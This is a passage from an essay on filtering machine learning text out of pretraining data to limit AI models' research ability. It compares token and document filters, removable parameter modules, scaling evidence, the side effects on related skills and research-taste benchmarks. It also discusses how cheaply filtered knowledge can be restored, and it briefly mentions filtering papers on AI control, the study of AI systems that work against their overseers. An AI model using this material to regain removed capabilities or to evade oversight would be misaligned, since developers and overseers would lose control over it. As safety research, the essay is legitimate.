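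*Deep Ignorance* could measure its filter's effect on a modest budget because a model with 6.9 billion parameters can answer WMDP-Bio's multiple-choice questions well enough for the effect to show. OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement for gpt-oss include PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce the results of published AI papers. A small research model would probably fail almost all of PaperBench's tasks, whether or not its training data had been filtered.

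MMLU includes 112 multiple-choice questions about machine learning. With that few, a score of 45% has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss of knowledge. A developer could make a larger test as EleutherAI did for its experiment with abstracts, by having a language model write questions from papers. The developer could then discard any questions that other models could answer from the options alone. This would take little work and would show whether a filter had removed facts about machine learning, but not whether it had made a model worse at research.

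## Removing single tokens, and what happens as models grow

Suppose a biology paper describes an experiment on zebrafish embryos in 9,000 tokens, and 300 of them explain how the researchers trained a neural network to count dividing cells. A filter that judges whole documents can only keep the whole paper or remove all of it, which loses 8,700 tokens of biology. Token-level filtering lets the developer remove the passage about the network and keep the rest.

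Mixed documents like this seem to be common. Rathi and Radford labelled individual medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages. About 77% of the pages had at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than 10% medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages, and just half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Removing the flagged pages would discard as much other text as medical text, and would still leave medical passages on many of the remaining pages.

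Those leftover passages matter because a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents.

The wasted text matters most to a developer who is short of data. The usual remedy is to train on the remaining text again, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites earlier work in which the returns from repetition diminished after about four passes.

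### Hiding tokens or ignoring them

Here is how part of the zebrafish paper might look, with the machine learning passage in bold:

> We photographed the embryos every hour. **We fine-tuned a convolutional network for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.** The network counted 412 dividing cells, twice as many as in untreated embryos.

Pretraining aims to reduce the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. With loss masking, the model reads all three sentences, but the training program leaves its errors on the bold one out of the loss, and so never adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting that sentence.

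With hiding, the program also replaces each bold token with a placeholder, so the words never reach the model. Rathi and Radford call this removal.

Loss masking keeps the text coherent, which helps the model interpret "The network counted". But the model may still learn something about the bold words, because it can use them to predict the third sentence. Hiding the bold words prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

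### How Rathi and Radford labelled tokens

People rarely label text one token at a time, so Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of another model, Google's open Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that activity into thousands of separate features. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones. Rathi and Radford discarded features whose descriptions fitted badly, which left 600.

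They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, which let them mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running Gemma on the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs much less. It combines two small language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security depending on the words around it. Its F1 score was 0.89 on web pages, compared with 0.81 for a classifier built on the larger version of ModernBERT. Both scores measure agreement with the Gemma labels, which contain mistakes.

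The classifier has fewer than half a billion parameters. Running it on a corpus would take well under 1% of the compute needed to train a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text.

### What the models lost

To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering reduced knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

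They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated the compute slowdown on medical text. The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with hidden tokens.

If each filtered model took 7,000 hours of chip time to train, an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered one on medical text after about 233 hours, and the token-filtered one after one hour.

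The 7,000-fold figure is less precise than it sounds, because it probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models Rathi and Radford trained. They increased the training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters, and the 1.8-billion-parameter model took about 900 times as much compute as the smallest one. Dividing the largest model's compute by 7,000 gives well below what the smallest model used.

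A very large slowdown can also correspond to a modest difference in loss, because each improvement in prediction takes much more computing than the last. The gap between the two filters looks smaller on exams. Both brought the 1.8-billion-parameter models close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, although token filtering lowered scores further on one of them. Token filtering slightly reduced scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities.

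The difference was clearer when the models had to write answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the token-filtered models' answers roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Document filtering had a milder effect. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with their own models and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with hidden tokens needed 230,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, which is only about 13 arXiv papers' worth of text. A model trained after document filtering needed 100,000. Token filtering hurt both medical and biology answers more than document filtering did. Both filters hurt medical answers about three times as much as biology answers, so this test gives little sign that token filtering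 was more selective.

When Rathi and Radford began loss masking 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they used it from the start. A developer who filtered machine learning text only from midtraining would probably get much less benefit, even though midtraining is where research papers are most concentrated.

### Learning from rough labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the Gemma labels on about 11% of tokens. The experiment with randomly flipped labels started at that level of disagreement, so it doesn't show how well a nearly perfect filter would work.

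Rathi and Radford also tested whether token classifiers need token-level labels. They had Claude label whole sentences or documents, gave each token the label of the text it came from, and trained token classifiers on these labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token-level labels, although the difference grew in larger models. This is encouraging for filtering machine learning text, where document labels are much easier to get than token labels.

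In another test, they trained a large token classifier and a large document classifier, each on labels from a much weaker classifier. The token classifier became more accurate than its teacher, but the document classifier became less accurate. One possible reason is that a wrong document label applies to everything in the text, while a token classifier is trained on the same words in many other documents, so the mistakes can average out.

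### Filtering the zebrafish paper

The main-subject rule keeps applied papers to preserve their scientific results. If a filter can remove the methods and keep the results, there is little reason to keep these papers whole. A token-level rule could reasonably cover any passage about building or training a learning system, in any kind of document.

Suppose the token classifier catches 90% of the 300 machine learning tokens in the zebrafish paper and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

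| Filter | Machine learning tokens left | Biology tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper | 300 | 0 |
| Remove the paper | 0 | 8,700 |
| Remove flagged tokens | 30 | 87 |

The remaining 30 tokens could still matter if they included the most useful detail, such as the learning rate.

This method is probably harder to apply to machine learning than to medicine, because many machine learning terms are everyday words. A biology paper can use "model" for a species, "network" for a set of genes and "learning" for something a fish does, so the classifier would need many labelled examples of these other meanings. For the same reason, document labels might work less well than they did for medicine.

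Filtering within a passage also requires judgement. The sentence "The network counted 412 dividing cells" mentions a neural network but mainly reports a biological result, so the filter should keep it. A sentence saying that the researchers set aside images from two fish for testing is harder to classify, because this is good statistical practice in any field but also an important part of running a machine learning experiment.

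In code, if a filter hides a program's training function, later lines will call a function the model never saw. Loss masking might suit code better because the model could still read the complete program. Rathi and Radford trained on educational web pages, so their results don't show whether it does.

They tested whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to refuse. After refusal training, the model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and refused few ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Small token-filtered models, however, were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer who filtered out all of machine learning might therefore find it hard to teach the model to refuse questions about frontier training but attempt ones about scikit-learn.

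### Steering knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

Shilov and colleagues tried a different approach, which they call selective gradient masking. The model reads the unwanted text but stores what it learns in a part of the network that the developer later deletes. A gradient specifies how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and masking sets some of those adjustments to zero.

In their test, they tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia:

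1. Reserve a small part of every layer for biology. Here it was 1 of 32 attention heads, which combine information from different tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token further.
2. Sort the articles with a classifier. It labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. Shilov and colleagues marked a tenth of the remaining text as safe and left the rest unlabelled.
3. When the model reads a biology article, let it use the whole network to make predictions, but adjust only the reserved weights.
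4. When it reads a safe article, switch off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
5. When it reads an unlabelled article, train the whole network as usual.
6. After training, set all the reserved weights to zero.

The method is meant to handle biology text that the classifier misses. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, training on an unlabelled biology passage should mostly adjust those weights, and the final step then deletes what the model learned from that passage.

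Shilov and colleagues checked this with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, their 64-million-parameter model received ordinary training on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as a normal model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage was lower in larger models, but even the largest model they tested was tiny.

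The next table adds the method to the earlier comparison of the weak Wikipedia filter, which removed only biology, and the strict one. The percentages again show how much less or more compute an unfiltered model would need to match each result. The last column shows how many biology tokens it took to restore the lost knowledge.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge | Tokens to relearn biology |
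|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | About 6% less | 92 million |

In Rathi and Radford's terms, 95% less is a 20-fold slowdown and 99% less is a 100-fold one.

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge. It harmed neighbouring sciences less than the strict filter did, but much more than the weak one. Its disadvantage is a compute penalty of about 6% on general knowledge. It uses training time on text and later deletes what the model learned from it, whereas the filters use that time on replacement articles.

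The method was no harder to undo than filtering, since the difference between 85 and 92 million tokens is only 25 steps of fine-tuning. Both amounts are far more than the 13 million tokens needed after RMU, an unlearning method similar to circuit breaking. Both are also about two-thirds of all the biology text in the corpus, so the models had to relearn most of the subject rather than recover knowledge they still had.

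Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea by giving each unwanted subject its own removable module. Their subjects were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and the programming language Lisp. Together, these made up only about 1% of the training data. This data is unusually close in form to machine learning content, since it includes both code and computer science papers from arXiv.

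In one test, only half of the data was labelled. A filter that kept everything unlabelled worked poorly: the resulting model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%. This advantage matters for a subject like machine learning, where a classifier will probably miss many forum answers and configuration files.

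With both methods, the company that trains the model can easily reverse a cap on AI research by skipping the deletion. Shilov and colleagues see this as a benefit, because trusted users could have the full model. In the strictest version of their method, the full model learned biology very inefficiently, but in looser versions it learned much more and still lost most of that knowledge on deletion. A laboratory could therefore release the reduced model and keep the full one for its own AI research, without paying for a second training run.

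### Whether the trends continue

Four studies have compared filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes.

| Study | Parameters | Effect of the filter as models grew | Fine-tuning needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Stronger | A smaller share of pretraining computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filter | 113 million to 1 billion | Little change | From 130,000 to 100,000 tokens |
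| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Stronger | A fixed 500,000 tokens restored less |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Stronger | More computing |

Filtering works better on larger models, even though they learn more from each example. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mainly by learning how language works in general, which they can do without the removed text. Larger models also learn the details of a subject if their training data includes them, so filtering leaves a large model further behind an unfiltered one of the same size.

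The protein models show this pattern when tested on predicting how mutations affect a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

The evidence on durability is less consistent. Maiwald and colleagues measured how much compute it took to restore the models' ability to predict viral proteins, in exaFLOPs (a billion billion arithmetic operations each). Recovery took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning but had more to regain.

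Part of this increase comes from the larger model's heavier computing per token, which was 4.1 times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 650-million one. Dividing the larger model's range by that ratio gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's 4.1 to 4.6, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens. At every size, recovery took less than half a percent of the 315 billion tokens used in pretraining.

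Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. The results probably differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, which makes any fixed amount of fine-tuning a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of data for every model. These results don't support relying on model size to make a filter hard to undo.

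The largest of these models had 5 billion parameters, and leading companies probably use at least ten thousand times as much compute to train a frontier model. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at their two largest sizes, and they say they have not verified that the trend continues at frontier scale.

The trend could also reverse if, as Rathi and Radford caution, much larger models can learn from the few examples a filter misses. They trained their largest model on about 36 billion tokens. A filter with the same recall would miss nearly 300 times as much text in a 10-trillion-token corpus where the subject was equally common.

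On the other hand, the amount of medical text the filter missed must have grown about 30-fold between the smallest and largest models, and the filter still became more effective. Machine learning is also much rarer on the web than medicine is in FineWeb-Edu, so a filter with similar recall would leave less of it behind. I expect the gap to keep widening for models somewhat larger than 5 billion parameters, but these studies are weak evidence about models trained with thousands of times more compute.

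A developer could at least test cheaply whether token filtering affects machine learning knowledge the way it affects medical knowledge. Small models can't do AI research, but they can predict the text of machine learning papers. Training a series of them with and without a token filter, at sizes like those Rathi and Radford used, would show how large the compute slowdown is and whether it grows with model size.

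## What else a model would lose

A tutorial on training an image classifier may also teach how to load a table, fill in missing values, plot a distribution and tell a pattern from a coincidence. Filtering out the tutorial also removes those lessons. Most of them appear in many other documents, but a filtered model would probably lose some ability in related fields, and the people who use and build it would lose help they now rely on.

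### How large the missing slice is

The first stage of training for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used 76.9% general web text, 12.6% academic PDFs, 7.1% code and 3.4% mathematics, according to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). The table combines these shares with the earlier estimates of how common machine learning content is.

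| Part of the mix | Share of the mix | Assumed machine learning share of that part | Machine learning as a share of the whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | 76.9% | 0.05–0.5% | 0.04–0.4% |
| Academic PDFs | 12.6% | 1–5% | 0.1–0.6% |
| Code | 7.1% | 0.5–3% | 0.04–0.2% |
| Total | 96.6% | | 0.2–1.2% |

The range for academic PDFs is a guess. It is far below machine learning's share of arXiv because medicine, biology and many other fields publish most of their papers elsewhere.

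An accurate filter would therefore remove at most about 1% of such a mix. The best recent experiments on what training text contributes removed entire categories of text, which are many times larger.

### What code and mathematics contribute

Researchers long suspected that code makes a language model better at reasoning in general, and two older studies supported this. Ma and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on mixed code and text improved logical, scientific, analogical and legal reasoning, and Aryabumi and colleagues got their best overall results when about a quarter of the corpus was code. If they were right, removing machine learning code might make a model slightly worse at reasoning about many kinds of problems.

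Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, came to a different conclusion, largely because they defined code more narrowly. They sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens into seven categories, including one for standalone programs, mainly from GitHub, and another for notebooks, question-and-answer pages and other documents that mix code with explanation. They then trained one model on all seven categories, one without the standalone code and one without the mathematics. They replaced the removed text with more from the other categories, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

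The model trained without standalone code was much worse at programming but better at mathematics. The model trained with it scored about 14% lower on average across the mathematics tests and about 2% lower on two tests of common sense. When the amount of training is fixed, each token of code replaces a token of something else.

Including mathematics in the training data raised scores on competitive programming problems from the site CodeForces by 37%, but lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does. Smaller models, with 1 billion and 5 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. A developer therefore can't predict a filter's side effects just by listing the subjects that seem closest to the one it removes.

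If a model can still reason well without any standalone code in its training data, removing the 0.5% to 3% of that code that is about machine learning should do little harm to its general reasoning.

Losing documents that mix code with explanation is more of a worry. Zhao and colleagues think these documents account for much of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to code, and a lot of machine learning teaching material has this form. However, every model in the experiment was trained on documents of this kind, so nobody knows what removing them would do.

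A further test suggests that a text's structure matters as well as its subject. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with an equal amount of mathematical text that had clearly laid-out steps. Average mathematics scores rose by about 18%, with the largest gains on hard problems, but scores on simple word problems fell by 6%. If machine learning tutorials are unusually rich in worked reasoning, removing them could harm a model more than their 1% share suggests.

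*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) also found that a small share of such text can help. Its experiments trained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematics from ordinary web pages and a collection of worked solutions. The model's prediction error fell significantly when worked solutions made up 10% of the mix, and was only slightly lower at 20%. But even 10% is at least eight times the machine learning share estimated above, and a frontier corpus has many other sources of worked reasoning.

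No comparable recent experiment seems to have removed only scientific papers. Zhao and colleagues took part of their mathematics data from arXiv, so their results give some evidence about mathematical papers but not about machine learning papers.

### Which neighbouring skills are at risk

Python programming is probably the skill least at risk. GitHub counts about 6% of new Python repositories as AI-related, so removing all of them would still leave a great deal of Python code.

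Data analysis is more likely to be lost. Many of the Kaggle notebooks in The Stack v2 clean a table, join it to another and plot the results before training a model. A filter that classifies each notebook by its main subject would remove the analysis along with the training code. Removing only the cells that train or test a model would keep most of the ordinary analysis.

A filtered model would lose some parts of statistics more than others. It could still learn about t-tests and survey sampling from textbooks, but it might be noticeably weaker on cross-validation (repeatedly testing a prediction method on data held back from it), because so many of the explanations are in machine learning courses. In optimisation, filtering would probably leave material on scheduling and linear programming but remove much of the practical advice on noisy problems with millions of variables.

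A model could get worse at scientific computing if the classifier makes mistakes. Some physicists write simulations in PyTorch or JAX because these libraries calculate derivatives automatically and run well on GPUs. The main-subject rule keeps their code, but a filter that relied on import statements would remove it.

EleutherAI's filtered models held up on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks would probably not reveal these losses. A developer would therefore need a separate test for each related skill, and would ideally write these tests before choosing the filter's threshold.

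### Why Anthropic decided against filtering for weapons

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company had not adopted filtering as its defence against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering is appealing because a model without knowledge of a subject can't help with it, even if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights.

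But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, the models' abilities in these areas fell relatively little. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved these filters, but they would probably have had to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models get better at looking things up. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor conversations, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

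This is compatible with Anthropic's own experiment from August 2025, though it may look like a reversal. In that experiment, Chen and colleagues removed about a third of a medium-sized model's above-chance score on weapons questions. That is a real effect, but a company that wants its model to be truly unhelpful with weapons would reasonably call it small. They also left open how precisely a filter could separate dangerous knowledge from the general science around it.

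Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, replied that Wei's account was useful but left out too much to support a firm conclusion. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages, how much harmless knowledge the models had lost for each reduction in dangerous knowledge, and whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks designed by experts. He also asked whether Anthropic had run all of the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. This last question matters because Wei said only what the broadest filter would probably have required.

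O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had tried to repair the damage. In his team's experiments, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless biological knowledge. He called the choice of replacement text a subtle but important setting. The published MMLU scores are consistent with his view, but the filter with related replacements also removed fewer midtraining documents, so the replacements may explain only part of the benefit.

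Suitable replacements for the filtered machine learning data would include notebooks that analyse data without training a model and numerical Python from physics and engineering. A developer should probably add them throughout pretraining. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, worked solutions helped most when they were in the training data from the start. With the total amount held fixed, the model's error rose steadily the longer the researchers delayed them.

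### Two models from one base

O'Brien suggested a way to keep a dangerous subject available to the people who need it. A developer would pretrain one base model on filtered data and make two copies after midtraining. One copy would go straight to ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. He guessed that this copy might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The other copy would train on the filtered-out text and any other sensitive material before post-training. Only registered users, such as biologists, could use this specialist model.

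For machine learning, the extra training would take little compute. By the earlier estimates, a 24-trillion-token web corpus, public code and arXiv together contain 21 to 156 billion tokens of machine learning content. One pass over it would be 0.1% to 0.7% of a 24-trillion-token training run. The developer would also have to do post-training twice. The specialist might still be somewhat worse than a model trained on the material throughout pretraining, but the developer could make several passes and still use very little compute.

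Branching makes sense for biology because the main danger comes from members of the public, and the developer can check who registers to use the specialist model. For AI research, the specialist model's first users would be the developer's own researchers, so branching would not slow the company unless someone else decided who could use that model.

### Is machine learning more entangled than weapons biology?

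Wei had difficulty making a filter broad enough to work without causing the model to lose too much other knowledge. This problem seems worse for machine learning in one respect, because far more people need to use it for ordinary work, and the material that would help them would often also help someone doing AI research.

Machine learning may overlap with the rest of science less than it seems to. Hao and colleagues' classifier flagged under 1% of natural science papers as using AI. Many of the papers it classified date from before AI methods were common, so the current share is surely higher, but most science does not depend on machine learning. The main-subject rule would also keep papers that apply machine learning.

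A filter meant to limit AI research can also miss more than a weapons filter can and still be useful. One person with working instructions for a weapon could cause a catastrophe, so a weapons filter that removes only a third of the knowledge is poor protection. The concern about AI research is mostly its overall speed, so a filter that made models a third less useful for it might be worth having. A developer could therefore choose a narrower filter than Anthropic would have needed for weapons, and keep more of the model's related skills.

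Within machine learning, too, some topics are more entangled with ordinary work than others. Hardly anyone outside a few dozen organisations needs to know how to split a training run across thousands of chips, so frontier methods may be easier to separate from useful work than weapons biology is. Scikit-learn tutorials and training-loop code are at least as entangled with ordinary work as the biology that Anthropic was unwilling to lose. However, Wei's narrow filters had little effect, and a model that had learned the rest of machine learning could probably work out much of what a frontier filter removed.

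Wei noted that the tradeoff could be quite different for other risks. He would not rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their overseers. Filtering them would serve Millidge's original purpose better than a cap on AI research.

### What users would lose

A hospital analyst might want to predict which patients will return within a month. A language model trained on the filtered data could explain what readmission means, write the database query and summarise published studies, because the filter keeps applied papers. But it might not flag a column in the data that records something that happens only after a patient returns. The analyst's predictive model could then score very well in testing but be useless for predicting readmissions on the ward.

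A filtered model would also be worse at checking published research. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a paper and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. This ability would help catch errors in any science that relies on computation. A filtered model would probably keep much of it for ordinary statistical papers and lose some of it for papers that involve training a neural network.

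Safety researchers would be among the worst affected. They often train a model with a known flaw to see whether a method can detect it, which takes the same skills as other machine learning research. A specialist branch could help them, but it could also help with research that makes AI more powerful.

The model would also understand less about AI. A member of Tice and colleagues' team wrote in an online discussion that the team did not expect to recommend removing general discussion of AI from training data. They feared that removing it would make models much worse at reasoning about AI, and so worse at helping with alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public on the risks. The main-subject rule would do less damage because it keeps news and policy documents. But a model trained on a thousand articles about chatbots and nothing about how they work might repeat a company's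 exaggerated claims without being able to judge them. This seems a serious drawback, since people increasingly ask AI systems about AI.

### What developers would lose

Anthropic publishes more than most companies about how much it relies on its own models. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites two figures from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned share sale. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

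These figures overstate what a filter would take away, because much of a company's code runs websites, billing and internal tools, and a model without machine learning knowledge could still write that code. A model's share of research work is a better guide. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but the same method gave less than 1% in February.

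Some of this help requires judgement. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

An outside estimate gives some idea of what the help is worth. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises its findings: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the increase. Without that assistance, the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Progress that now takes a year would take 20 months:

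12 months × 2 ÷ 1.2 = 20 months

METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, so the same calculation gives 13 to 25 months. A filter would slow work down less than this, because the filtered model could still help with ordinary programming. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

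Even a delay of a few months would seriously hurt a company in a close race, and Anthropic expects the advantage to grow. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company believes a drastic AI-driven acceleration is imminent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the original filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, a filter that worked on all of Anthropic's models would defeat its main business plan.

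As models get better at AI research, developers give up more by filtering them and so have less incentive to do it, even though the case for capping that ability gets stronger. Companies may still be willing to filter the models they sell. They would lose some customers, but their own research would be unaffected, and filtering might hold back competitors who rent those models.

An agreement among all the leading developers would change the incentive, but each would want to know that the others were complying. Anthropic proposes measuring the share of AI research and development that AI performs, which could help because that share should fall if a company has filtered every model it uses. Anthropic also proposes measuring how a company divides up its computing power, but this would be much less useful for catching cheats, because restoring the missing knowledge to a secret copy might take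 less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training run.

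## Whether missing knowledge would limit AI research ability

The filtering experiments mostly tested what models knew about a subject. The proposal also assumes that a model can't do machine learning research without knowing the literature. This could be wrong, because a capable model might look up what it needs, learn it in later training or work it out itself.

### Knowing the field and doing research

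Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a new way of selecting training data improves a small language model. They need to know facts, such as what earlier studies found about removing duplicates. They need to know the tools well enough to start a training run in PyTorch and fix it when the chip runs out of memory. They also have to choose which comparison to run, judge whether a difference in results is just noise, and decide what to try next.

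Researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste". *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into strategic taste, or choosing a problem, and tactical taste, or choosing how to approach it.

Filtering clearly reduces knowledge of facts, at least in biology and medicine. It would probably also make a model less familiar with machine learning tools, because it would remove tutorials and example code that teach them. Its effect on research taste is much less certain. Changing one thing at a time and repeating a measurement are good practice in every science, and the filter would keep most of the text that teaches them. But a sense of which ideas are promising depends partly on knowing what other people have tried.

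### Measuring research ability

Most tests of AI research ability measure all of these together. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure only how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments.

| Test | What the AI system does | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Reproduces the results of published AI papers | Careful reading, tools and debugging |
| MLE-bench | Enters past Kaggle competitions | Tools and standard methods |
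| RE-Bench | Improves a result on an open-ended engineering task | Tools and some research taste |
| TasteVal | Proposes experiments for another agent to run | Research taste and knowledge of methods |

AI systems already do well on tests that combine these skills. Jaffe and Sherburn cite a July 2026 METR study in which agents were nearly as cost-effective as expert researchers on optimisation tasks similar to frontier work.

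In TasteVal, the model under test, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and interprets the results, while a second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. For each task, the Researcher gets internet access, 40 hours of computing on one H100, and up to five days.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to play the Researcher, with at least two on each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They then calculated

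compute multiplier = compute the best human attempt needed ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved more slowly. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

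Real research is usually messier than these tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

TasteVal also gives the Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test strategic taste. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It gave models the literature up to 2025, had them write research proposals, and compared these with research published in 2026. The models chose similar broad directions to the published research but fell far short of matching its specific approaches. Having the literature was therefore not enough to match researchers' choices, though a proposal can be good without resembling published work. People also disagree about such choices. Anthropic built a test of 92 comparisons between safety research proposals, and estimates that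 human researchers agree with its answers 77% of the time.

### How much research taste depends on the literature

Jaffe and Sherburn classified the TasteVal submissions by originality. Of the human experts' submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined several published methods, and 8% changed a published method structurally. None of these submissions, or of the 540 they checked from AI models, contained a component new to the literature.

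Doing well on these tasks largely means knowing the published methods and combining them skilfully. The experts all had relevant research experience, but still spent 4 to 16 hours reviewing the literature before they began. This reliance on published work is the best reason to expect that filtering would make a model worse at research as well as at quizzes.

Other parts of research taste seem to come from sources other than machine learning papers. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, although it had presumably been trained on thousands of machine learning papers. A filtered model could learn the habit of repeating experiments from a textbook on laboratory science.

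### Looking things up

Search is the easiest way for a model to get knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. EleutherAI's filtered models answered questions nearly as well as unfiltered ones when given the right abstract. But using an unfamiliar programming library is a harder test and closer to research.

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, collected library functions that were new or had changed since December 2023. They kept only the programming tasks that a model failed three times out of three without help, then gave it different kinds of information about the function. These are the results for their main model, which has 7 billion parameters:

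| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

Even a small model can often use a function it never learned about if someone gives it the right page of documentation. It did much worse when it had to rely on a search through the documentation of many functions, and it still did worse when the search found the right page. Fine-tuning on other functions helped mainly when the prompt included the documentation. A developer could therefore probably train a filtered model to use manuals better without teaching it any machine learning.

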